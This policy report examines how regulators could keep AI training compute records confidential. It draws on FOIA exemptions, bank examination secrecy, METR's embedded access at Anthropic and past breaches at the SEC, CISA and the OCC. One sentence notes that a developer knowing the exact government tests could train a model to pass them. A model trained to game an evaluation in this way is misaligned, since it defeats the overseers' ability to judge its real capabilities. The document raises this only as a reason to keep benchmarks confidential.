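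Section 1761(h) offers stronger protection but wouldn't fit every report. It would protect the lists of remote users in license applications, as well as the reports that US-headquartered companies file to export chips without a license under the November 2026 rule. It would be an odd basis for collecting reports on an American developer's training run in Texas, because nothing is exported. The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers relied on a third law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no comparable secrecy clause. Reports under such a rule might depend on Exemption 4 for protection.

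Section 705, like much of the Defense Production Act, also lapses unless Congress renews it. When the earlier export law lapsed, the D.C. Circuit still let the Commerce Department withhold license information, but the court had to infer that Congress wanted the protection to continue. A new statute should provide explicitly that the records stay confidential after the power to collect them lapses.

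Congress can see many of the records either way. Under section 1761(h), a committee that receives confidential information may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has access. Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, and FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress. The department could try to negotiate conditions before handing over the imagined reports, such as letting members' staff read them without making copies. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member who read the developer's name aloud on the floor would probably face no penalty outside Congress.

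### The suit over the White House testing framework

The main pending FOIA case on AI mostly concerns the government's own rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most advanced models. The government could also help select "trusted partners" to receive those models before other customers. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only invited companies would know the details.

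On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies, including the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, along with similar information about GOLD EAGLE, a program through which the government and AI companies coordinate on software flaws. The group sued on September 1.

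*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the Office of Science and Technology Policy soon produced 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint report with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement, after which the administration did not release the key documents.

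On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records that it had found for the narrowed request, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index:

- The seven-page framework, dated July 31, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.
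- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which it withheld under Exemption 5. The government identified this as the record on legal authority.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails, that told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared. It withheld these under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, another law with an expiry date. For Exemption 4, it said it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of November 6.

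The claim about customer lists comes closest to workload records. Customers' identities are commercial information under the Ninth Circuit's test, and a developer may well have supplied its list believing that officials would keep it private. But a message that the government has cleared a company also records a government decision. The Department of Justice advises that businesses can't normally expect secrecy for what the government pays them, because the payments reflect the government's own actions. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the names of cleared partners. If all of them came from one developer's customer list, however, publishing the government's decisions would also publish part of that list.

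Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules prevent Congress from overseeing the program, courts from reviewing it, excluded companies from learning why they were left out, and the public from checking whether officials favored particular companies. The group is asking only for the procedures, terms and participants, not for classified tests or thresholds. It quotes a White House official acknowledging in August that the framework was unclassified, which makes the later reliance on Exemption 1 harder to understand.

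Officials have a case for some secrecy. Defenders have cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker might want to know which companies have early access to a model that is good at hacking. Companies may also be less candid with officials who publish what they receive. These arguments apply better to the tests and customer lists than to the framework itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

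The same division would suit a program that collected workload records. The department could publish the reporting threshold, the form, the legal authority and the rules on who may read the reports, without exposing any customer. The public could then judge the program without reading the reports. But a requester could not overcome Exemption 4 or a secrecy statute by citing the public interest in disclosure, since neither requires an agency to weigh that interest against a company's interest in secrecy. The department would have to choose openness, or Congress would have to require it.

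### California, Britain and the European Union

California's SB 53 has a narrow exemption from the state's Public Records Act for reports of serious safety incidents, companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and whistleblower reports. The state emergency office may share safety reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must consider the risk to trade secrets when it does so.

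SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the imagined request, but does not require them to file workload records. If another California agency obtained those records, SB 53's public-records exemption would not cover them. To withhold them, the agency would have to rely on other exemptions in the Public Records Act, including one that incorporates the state's trade secret privilege.

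Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 better protects a developer whose secrets a compute operator submitted. Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from another person if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person "or any other person" could sue. An operator's report could therefore be exempt because of the developer's right to sue. The exemption is absolute, so the Act doesn't require a separate public-interest test. But officials still have to consider the public interest, because a strong public interest in disclosure can be a defense to a claim for breach of confidence.

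Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would prejudice, or would be likely to prejudice, anyone's commercial interests. Again, the developer's interests count, whoever submitted the report. Even when the exemption applies, officials may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. They might withhold the chip count for an unreleased model but publish it a few years later, when the competitive harm had faded and the public still wanted to know how much computing the model had taken. British guidance encourages authorities to consult affected companies, but the Act gives those companies no right to be notified. The Information Commissioner hears complaints from requesters, so a developer that wanted to stop a release would normally have to go to court.

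EU Regulation 1049/2001 governs access to documents held by the European Commission, Parliament and Council. It would apply to the figures on training compute that developers give to the Commission's AI Office under the AI Act. Under Article 4(2), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a person's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must still release any parts of the document that the exceptions don't cover. The exceptions generally last at most 30 years, but those for commercial interests can continue longer if necessary.

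Article 4(4) requires the institution to consult the third party that a document came from, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. As in the United States, that third party would probably be the company that submitted the document, so an operator's customer might not hear about a request. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that a drug maker's clinical report was confidential as a whole, and the company lost because it had not given such an explanation. Records held by a national authority fall under that country's own access law, so requests for the same training report could have different outcomes in Brussels, Paris and Berlin.

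## Applying the secrecy rules for bank examinations

Bank supervisors have long routinely read the confidential records of banks and their customers. The main US supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Their examiners read loan files and internal risk reports, question managers, and tell the bank what it must fix. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year. Nearly everything that passes between examiner and bank stays secret, under rules stricter than FOIA's Exemption 4. A regulator that wanted to inspect workload records regularly might copy those rules, but some would suit compute operators much better than others.

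### What the rules cover and whom a bank may tell

The protected material is called confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, includes nonpublic information that the agency created or obtained while supervising, investigating or disciplining a financial institution. It also includes anything derived from that information, so a bank's summary of an examination report is as confidential as the report.

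Under section 261.20 of the Federal Reserve's rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, examination information remains the agency's property even when a bank holds it. Unless the rules provide otherwise, nobody may disclose it without written permission from the agency's general counsel. Ownership lets the supervisor control the copies it shares. A bank needs the report to fix its problems, but if healthy banks could publish good ratings, depositors would suspect every bank that did not.

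A bank may share the information with its own directors and employees, and with those of its affiliates (companies under common ownership), when its business requires. It may also share it with outside lawyers, auditors and other contractors who have agreed in writing to protect it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) introduced much of this flexibility. The OCC's current list of permitted recipients is shorter, and neither agency's list includes investors, journalists or the bank's customers.

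Banks that break the rules can face heavy fines, and supervisors can ban individuals from banking. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million because employees had used confidential supervisory information in work for clients. One of them had come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and obtained documents from a former colleague still working there.

Criminal penalties are less certain. The OCC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), states that unauthorized disclosure may bring penalties under 18 U.S.C. 641, the statute on stealing government property, which allows up to ten years in prison. But in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit held that a health agency's unpublished plans for payment rates were neither property nor a "thing of value" under that statute. A law on workload records should therefore set its own penalty for disclosure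 rather than rely on the records counting as government property.

Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1906, is a better model because it protects a bank's customers directly. Under it, a bank examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, without permission can go to prison for up to a year. An equivalent for compute could make it a crime for an inspector to reveal a developer's name, chip count or data suppliers.

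### The changes proposed in 2026

On June 30, 2026, the FDIC proposed its first major revision of these rules in about three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The OCC followed with its own proposal in August, less than a month after the banking agencies jointly announced a "coordinated approach" to sensitive examination material, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The main change, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), is that banks could generally share this material with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking for approval each time. Orrick (2026) adds that the FDIC's list of recipients includes majority shareholders. The existing rules apply until the agencies adopt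 final versions.

The OCC (2026) thinks the current rules put too much weight on confidentiality, make it hard for banks to run their businesses, and limit the public's ability to hold the agency accountable. It would drop the reference to criminal penalties because it believes the warning deters banks from lawful disclosure. It would also claim ownership only of the copies it possesses, rather than of every copy. Its rights over copies held elsewhere would extend only as far as its restrictions on sharing them.

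Under the proposal, the conditions for sharing information depend on the recipient. A service provider would have to be a US company with a business need and a confidentiality agreement, and the bank would have to log the general categories of information it shared. A bank looking for a merger partner could show the information to no more than three candidates, each negotiating in good faith. Affiliates would face no special conditions, because the OCC considers their interests closely aligned with the bank's.

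That last provision would be dangerous for workload records. An operator's affiliate may be an AI developer that competes with the operator's customers, and the aligned interests that reassure the OCC would give the operator a reason to pass the information on. The merger provision has the same flaw, since an AI developer that offered to buy an operator could read inspection material about its rivals' training runs. A compute rule should bar affiliates and prospective merger partners from seeing anything about an identifiable customer. The requirements for logs and confidentiality agreements could easily be applied to workload records.

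The OCC would also generally stop withholding records once they are 25 years old, unless a FOIA exemption applied and it had good cause to keep withholding them. It reasons that records that old should reveal little about a bank's current condition that could help competitors. Most workload records would lose their value to competitors far sooner, so five years might be a reasonable default, with a longer period for the names of data suppliers.

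### Exemption 8 and the reasons behind it

FOIA has a separate exemption for bank supervision. Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports prepared by, on behalf of, or for the use of an agency that supervises financial institutions. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't require the information to be commercial or the company to have kept it private.

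Courts have read Exemption 8 broadly. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), a consumer group wanted OCC records on whether banks were obeying a law about disclosing the cost of credit. The D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them even though they did not concern any bank's financial health. Two years later, in *Gregory v. FDIC*, the same court applied the exemption to records about a bank that had closed. The 2016 requirement that an agency reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before withholding records also applies to Exemption 8.

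The exemption would still not cover a compute regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't supervise financial institutions, and a data center is not a financial institution. An operator that serves banks may already have some experience with these rules, because the OCC can examine certain companies that provide services to banks. But that authority covers the services provided to banks, not an AI developer's training run in the same building.

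In 2010, Congress extended Exemption 8 by declaring that every entity the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates or examines under the main securities exchange law counts as a financial institution. In *Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association v. SEC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this to FINRA, a private body that oversees stockbrokers, and let the SEC withhold records of its inspections of FINRA's arbitration program. If Congress passed a similar provision for compute operators, decades of case law supporting confidentiality would immediately apply to their records.

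Whether Congress should write that sentence depends on whether the reasons for the exemption apply. In *Heimann*, the D.C. Circuit said the exemption was meant to prevent bank runs and to encourage banks to be frank with examiners.

The argument that secrecy prevents bank runs applies poorly to compute operators. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so depositors who hear that examiners are worried may withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared. An operator holds no deposits. If an inspector reported that its cooling system kept failing, some customers might leave, but that would free chips for the others. An operator with large debts could go bankrupt if enough customers left, but so could most businesses. Secrecy is easier to justify for security weaknesses, which attackers could exploit, but only until the operator fixes them.

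The argument that secrecy encourages candor depends on how the regulator works. If operators only file a quarterly form with chip-hours and total FLOP, they have little to volunteer, and a penalty for false figures would probably do more to keep the form accurate than a promise of secrecy. But inspectors who visit the data center and ask engineers why two logs disagree need them to volunteer awkward facts. Engineers who expect their answers to become public will probably refer every question to a lawyer.

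Protecting customers is the strongest reason to keep workload records secret, although it plays a smaller role in the banking cases. Borrowers care whether their names are disclosed, but a competitor is more likely to learn how to build a better product from a switch log than from a loan file.

A new secrecy statute that qualifies under Exemption 3 would therefore fit better than an extension of Exemption 8. It could protect customers' records and frank conversations with inspectors while requiring the regulator to publish serious violations once they are fixed. Under Exemption 8, the journalist in the earlier example would probably get almost nothing, not even findings that concern only the operator's own conduct.

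### What the examination privilege protects

Bank supervisors rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges developed, to protect their records in lawsuits, because FOIA exemptions don't decide what a court may order an agency to produce. The leading decision is *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of the banking group Fleet/Norstar had sued the company for misleading them about its loans, and they demanded supervisory records from the OCC and the Federal Reserve.

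The D.C. Circuit explained that bank supervision is informal and more or less continuous. Examiners raise concerns and banks respond, usually without a formal order, and this works only if both sides can speak freely. The privilege therefore protects an agency's opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A court can still order an agency to hand over opinions for good cause. It considers how relevant they are, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid.

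Suppose a compute regulator had the same privilege and inspected the run on 60,000 chips from the FOIA example. Its file contains switch logs, average utilization, and an inspector's note that the operator's staff seem to have too much access to customer data. If the operator's shareholders sued, the privilege would cover the note, which is the regulator's opinion, but not the switch logs or the utilization figure, which are facts. Because that data could reveal the developer's design, the developer would need a protective order to protect it.

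A compute regulator doesn't have this privilege today. It could claim the more general privilege for agencies' internal deliberations, but that also mostly doesn't protect facts. Courts might eventually recognize an inspection privilege for a regulator that worked closely with operators, but a statute would settle this sooner.

Regulations alone may not be enough to keep examination records out of court. The OCC's current rule forbids a bank to disclose the agency's information in a lawsuit unless a federal court orders it to, after the OCC has had a chance to object. The Federal Reserve had a stricter rule when Procter & Gamble sued Bankers Trust over losses on derivatives. In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), the Sixth Circuit held that Congress had not authorized the Federal Reserve to make a bank disobey a court's order to produce documents. It told the trial judge to consider the bank examination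 privilege instead.

### Giving a supervisor privileged papers

Companies have their own privileges, the most important of which protects confidential communications with their lawyers. A company that shows such a communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency, so a company that cooperates with a regulator by sharing privileged documents may later have to give them to people who sue it.

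Congress made an exception for banking in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives privileged information to a banking supervisor during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. The law doesn't preserve the privilege against the supervisor that received the information.

The exception applies only to the agencies it names. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the bureau to the exception, and banks worried about giving it privileged papers. The bureau issued a regulation to reassure them, and Congress amended the statute to include it in December 2012. The exception would not cover a new compute regulator until Congress added it too.

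An operator would want this protection for a lawyer's memo on whether a customer's Chinese ownership triggers the November 2026 license requirement. Without it, the operator might withhold the memo from the regulator for fear that the customer could obtain it in a lawsuit. Non-waiver should be the easiest banking rule to copy, because it does the public little harm and removes a reason to hide legal advice from inspectors.

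A rule that preserves privilege would do almost nothing for workload records, because a power log does not become privileged merely when an operator sends it to its lawyer. A compute statute should provide that submitting a record affects neither the submitter's privileges nor anyone's trade secret rights, including a customer's.

### What happens to the operator's own logs

A bank's ordinary business records do not become confidential supervisory information when the bank is examined. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Regarding Availability of Information* (1997) already excluded from that category documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and still held. The OCC's proposal gives the example of a business plan. If the bank gives the OCC a copy as part of supervision, that copy is confidential supervisory information, but the one on the bank's computers is not.

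By the same rule, a switch log that an operator keeps for maintenance would remain an ordinary business record after an inspector had read it. The secrecy rules would protect the inspector's copy, and they would also protect a table created for the inspection, even if the operator held it. But the operator could use the original log as its contracts allowed, and someone who sued the operator could request the original without going through the regulator.

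The banking model has a serious limit: it leaves the operator as free as before to study its customers. The duty not to exploit the logs has to come from the customer's contract or from a separate provision binding the operator. Making the regulator the owner of every log it inspects would be the wrong remedy. Engineers would then need permission to use their own maintenance data, an operator accused of misuse could tell a court that the evidence belonged to the government, and customers might argue that the government had taken their trade secrets.

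The OCC's proposed definition of a service provider leaves out a bank's customers, so copying the rule directly could prevent an operator from telling a developer what it had reported about the developer's run in the table made for the inspection. The developer then could not correct an error or explain which fields were secret. A compute rule should let each customer see the records about its own jobs unless an investigator has a specific reason to keep an inquiry hidden.

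### Silicon Valley Bank and the cost of secrecy

Secrecy also protects supervisors from criticism. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Most of them held far more than the insured limit, and higher interest rates had sharply reduced the value of the bank's bonds. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank, along with examination letters and ratings it would normally have kept secret.

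The review showed that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had been slow to recognize how vulnerable it was becoming, and when they did find problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In November 2022 they told the bank that they planned to issue a formal finding about how it modeled interest rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they issued it.

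Critics of secrecy can argue that investors and large depositors would have pressed the bank to act if they had known about these warnings. Without secrecy, outsiders could also have asked why the Federal Reserve was letting so many findings go unresolved.

Supervisors can plausibly reply that publishing the findings in 2022 might only have started the run earlier, since the bank's depositors could leave within hours. That risk doesn't explain why the public should have to rely on the agency to decide whether to release the material afterward. The Federal Reserve's rules, as printed in the eCFR, let officials release most exempt records in the public interest but subject confidential supervisory information to a separate procedure. The agency might not have released the same material after a less embarrassing failure or one at a smaller bank.

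The law provides for some outside scrutiny. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the inspector general of the bank's federal regulator must review it. The Government Accountability Office reported on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general published a review that September. These reviewers could read the secret records without making all of them public.

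The argument that disclosure could cause runs is much weaker for compute operators than for banks, so regulators should have less freedom to hide their own mistakes. If an operator missed a barred customer for a year, the public should be able to find out whether the regulator had seen warnings in the ownership records. A statute could require an inspector general to publish a review within, say, six months of a serious failure. The review would need to include dates, findings and the regulator's response, but would rarely need to include switch logs or the names of innocent customers.

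### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a private arrangement that borrows from bank supervision but lacks its legal powers. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced models, and likened them to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff use company equipment and office space.

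Control over publication is quite different from that in banking. A bank examiner's report belongs to the agency, which normally keeps it secret, and the bank may not publish it. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can remove information from METR's reports, which banks cannot do with examiners' reports.

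METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed in November how much that power matters. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

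METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement, but they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have read.

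A British parliamentary committee asked to see METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. Anthropic's Pip White refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In a letter with the same title, sent that day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity could justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would protect it.

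Workload records would raise the same dispute, since Anthropic lists compute and training information among the information it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. If an operator had similar redaction rights over an inspector's report, it could hide evidence of its own failings by calling that evidence a customer's secret. The regulator should make the final decision on redactions after hearing from the customer. The inspector should also have the same right as METR to say when a redaction removes important evidence. The statute could name the legislative committees that may read the full report in confidence, so their access doesn't depend on the company's agreement.

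METR's working arrangements are easier to copy than its publication terms. Inspectors who use an operator's equipment on its premises can read second-by-second telemetry there and take away only their findings. Under a comparable OCC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), people given access to the agency's information may not copy it or remove it from the premises without authorization. Limiting copies also reduces the risk of theft, and thieves have already taken examination material from the OCC's email. Evaluators are targets too. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that someone was systematically probing its public systems and had tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake.

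On-site access has its own drawbacks. An inspector who depends on the operator's computers may not notice that someone has altered or left out a log, so the regulator should be able to check the records against power meter readings or chip invoices obtained from outside the company. The regulator also needs enough evidence to defend a penalty in court, so the inspector could take a sealed copy of the few records that show a violation and leave the rest on site. Anthropic admitted METR by agreement, but an operator under investigation would have good reason to withdraw its consent, so the right of entry would have to come from a statute or a license.

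## Limiting the damage if the stored records are stolen

A sealed copy that an inspector takes from an operator's premises is one more copy that could be stolen. If it goes to a regulator that collects records from the whole industry, a single theft may expose every operator's records. Penalties for unauthorized disclosure do little to deter foreign hackers. Rule-makers have more control over how many copies exist, what each one contains and how long it is kept.

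### Why a second copy adds risk

Suppose ten operators each hold their own customers' records, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others. Every customer uses one operator, and a breach exposes everything in the store. A customer's yearly exposure is then 5 percent. Now a regulator collects copies of all the records and guards them exactly as well as the operators do. A customer's records stay secret only if both stores hold, so the exposure becomes

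1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75 percent

The chance that everyone's records are stolen in the same year rises much more. Without the regulator's copy, thieves would have to breach all ten operators that year, and the chance of that is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. With the regulator's copy, breaching the regulator is enough, so the chance is about 5 percent. The chance of at least one breach somewhere rises only from 40 to 43 percent, so counting breaches would barely reveal the difference.

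The regulator's store may be more or less safe than an operator's. A foreign intelligence service would put more effort into a store that covers every large developer than into any one operator's, but a national agency may have better defenses than a small operator. The table shows results for different levels of yearly risk to the regulator's store, with each operator's risk held at 5 percent.

| Regulator's yearly chance of a breach | One customer's exposure | Chance that everyone's records leak together |
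|---|---|---|
| No central copy | 5% | Almost nil |
| 2% | 6.9% | About 2% |
| 5% | 9.75% | About 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | About 10% |

Better security at the regulator reduces the added risk but can't remove it while the operator keeps the original records. A central store would make customers safer only if the operator erased its own copy. For example, a small operator with a 15 percent risk of theft could send its logs to a regulator with a 2 percent risk and then delete its own copy. But operators need their billing records and recent telemetry, so few could do this straight away.

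Assuming that breaches are independent is also too simple. If all ten operators use the same remote-access software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them, so there was always a small chance of everyone's records leaking together. If the regulator uses that software too, its breaches will tend to coincide with the operators', and a customer's exposure will be somewhat below 9.75 percent. The percentages here are illustrative.

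### Three breaches of regulators

No US agency routinely collects training records yet, so the evidence about how such a store might fail comes from other industries.

The SEC runs EDGAR, the system through which public companies file their financial reports. Companies could first send a test filing to check that EDGAR would process it, and some included their real, unpublished earnings. Hackers copied thousands of these test filings in 2016. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, prosecutors alleged that the hackers used phishing, malware and directory traversal (getting a server to open folders that should be off limits), and that the scheme lasted from February 2016 to March 2017.

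The indictment shows how quickly thieves can profit from a stolen record. On May 19, 2016, one company's test filing reached EDGAR at 3:32 p.m., and the hackers copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced its earnings at 4:02, and the accomplice sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. The SEC (2019) alleged in its own complaint that traders had used stolen files before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

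SEC staff detected the intrusion in 2016, but the public did not learn of it until September 20, 2017. The agency's chairman, Clayton (2019), recalled in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that he first learned of it in August 2017, shortly after he took office. Piwowar (2017), a commissioner who had been there longer, said in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he too had only recently heard of it. The agency initially said it believed the hackers had not obtained personal information (Law360, *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*), but later analysis found the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people in a stolen filing (The Hedge Fund Journal, *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*).

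The second breach was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran an online tool in which chemical plants described their hazards and defenses. An intruder had access from January 23 to 26, 2024. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* traces the entry to a flaw in a remote-access appliance made by Ivanti. CISA (2024) found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but warned that they might have seen site security plans, vulnerability assessments and information submitted for checks on plant workers.

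CISA's letter to the plants is dated June 20, nearly five months after the intrusion. Journalists had reported the intrusion in March, when the agency confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. The program that used the tool had expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. The intruder may therefore have read security plans that CISA no longer had authority to require.

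The third breach exposed bank examination material at the OCC. According to WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress*, hackers had access to about 150,000 emails in more than 100 accounts from May 2024 to February 2025. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the hackers got in through a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person, and that it had administrator-level privileges.

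The OCC (2025) noticed unusual activity on February 11 and confirmed the next day that it was unauthorized. It gave brief public notice later that month and reported a major incident to Congress on April 8. When it wrote to the banks on April 14, it was still working out how much sensitive information about their finances the hackers had seen. Bloomberg reported that month that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had cut back what they sent the OCC electronically because they worried about the security of their own networks. A regulator that loses records may therefore find it harder to get more, even from companies it has the power to examine.

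Attackers have also targeted organizations that oversee AI. In May 2026, an attempt to obtain METR's internal data failed. That case is closer to a theft of workload records than the three breaches above, but because the attempt failed, it is evidence of a threat but doesn't show what harm a theft would do.

### Which failures would happen again

EDGAR's problem with test filings could recur as soon as a regulator opened a portal for workload records. An operator's engineers would want to check that uploads worked, and last month's real report would be the easiest file to test with. The regulator should give them made-up records for this. Requiring the regulator to erase test uploads every night would not have stopped the EDGAR thief, who needed only six minutes.

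Records sent by email would be harder to control than those in a well-guarded database. Suppose an inspector emails an operator's engineer to ask why two logs disagree, and the engineer replies with both logs attached. The most revealing records in the case are now in two mailboxes. The regulator should have a separate channel for such questions and block email attachments from operators.

Records could also remain in storage after they are no longer needed, as they did at CISA. The executive order behind the US reporting proposals lasted less than 15 months. If operators had started filing reports under it, the Commerce Department could have been left holding training plans it had no further use for.

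A stolen switch log would be useful mainly to a rival developer or a foreign government, whereas anyone with a brokerage account could profit from stolen earnings data. A few workload records could still interest investors, since a large customer's sudden drop in chip use might move a listed operator's share price. The theft would create little of the physical danger that comes from leaked chemical plant security plans, unless the regulator also collects plans of the data centers' defenses.

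Theft of workload records would be harder to detect from its effects than theft of unpublished earnings reports. SEC investigators examined the trades and found that the traders' success had a common source. A developer that copied a rival's way of dividing a model across thousands of chips would leave no comparable public trail. The harm could also last longer. Stolen earnings reports lose their value once the company announces its results, often within hours, but a developer may never publish its training methods.

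### Leaving the records with the operators

After the EDGAR breach, the SEC reconsidered its plan to collect monthly reports of what each mutual fund owned, on Form N-PORT. Commenters had warned that gathering trading data from the whole industry would make the agency a target, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Modifies Form N-PORT Filing Timeline* (2019). In December 2017 the SEC told larger funds to keep the information in their own records, where its examiners could still inspect it, until April 2019, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Delays N-Port Filing Requirements* (2017).

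The SEC (2019) then made part of this arrangement permanent. Instead of filing within 30 days of each month's end, funds would keep the monthly data and file three months' worth together, up to 60 days after the quarter ended. The January figures could be about 120 days old when filed, which would make them much less useful to a thief. Funds saved little work, because the SEC could still ask any of them for a month's data 30 days after the month ended. The SEC voted in 2024 to return to monthly filing, but in 2025 it postponed that change until at least late 2027.

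The same approach suits workload records, because few oversight tasks need every operator's telemetry in one place. Operators could report that a run had crossed a threshold and keep the supporting logs available for inspection. In the ten-operator example, a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would get a list of large runs but no switch traffic or checkpoint sizes.

The main drawback of leaving logs with the operator is that it could alter or delete one before the inspector arrives. The regulator can compare the log with outside records such as meter readings, and can also have the operator send a hash of each log as soon as the log is created. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character produces a different code. The regulator can store the hash and later use it to check that the log hasn't changed, although this doesn't show that the log was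 accurate in the first place.

Inspectors would also find it harder to notice a customer that had split a large project among several operators to stay below a threshold at each. Detecting this requires some central data, but customer names and total chip-hours would probably be enough for inspectors to know where to look.

Records may be least secure with small operators. A rule could require minimum security for detailed logs, or let small operators delete them sooner, since a small data center is unlikely to host the training runs that interest a regulator most.

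### Dividing what the regulator does keep

A regulator can store customers' names separately from their usage. One database links each customer's name to a code, and the other links the code to chip-hours. If each database has a 5 percent chance of being breached in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves breach both that year is 0.25 percent. The databases need different administrators and different accounts, because a single account with broad access, like the one that exposed the OCC's email, could open both.

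Replacing customer names with codes protects a customer with 200 chips much better than one with 60,000, whose name a thief may guess from the size of the job. The regulator could change the codes every quarter to stop a thief from following one customer's growth, but its own analysts would then need access to the names to study a long project.

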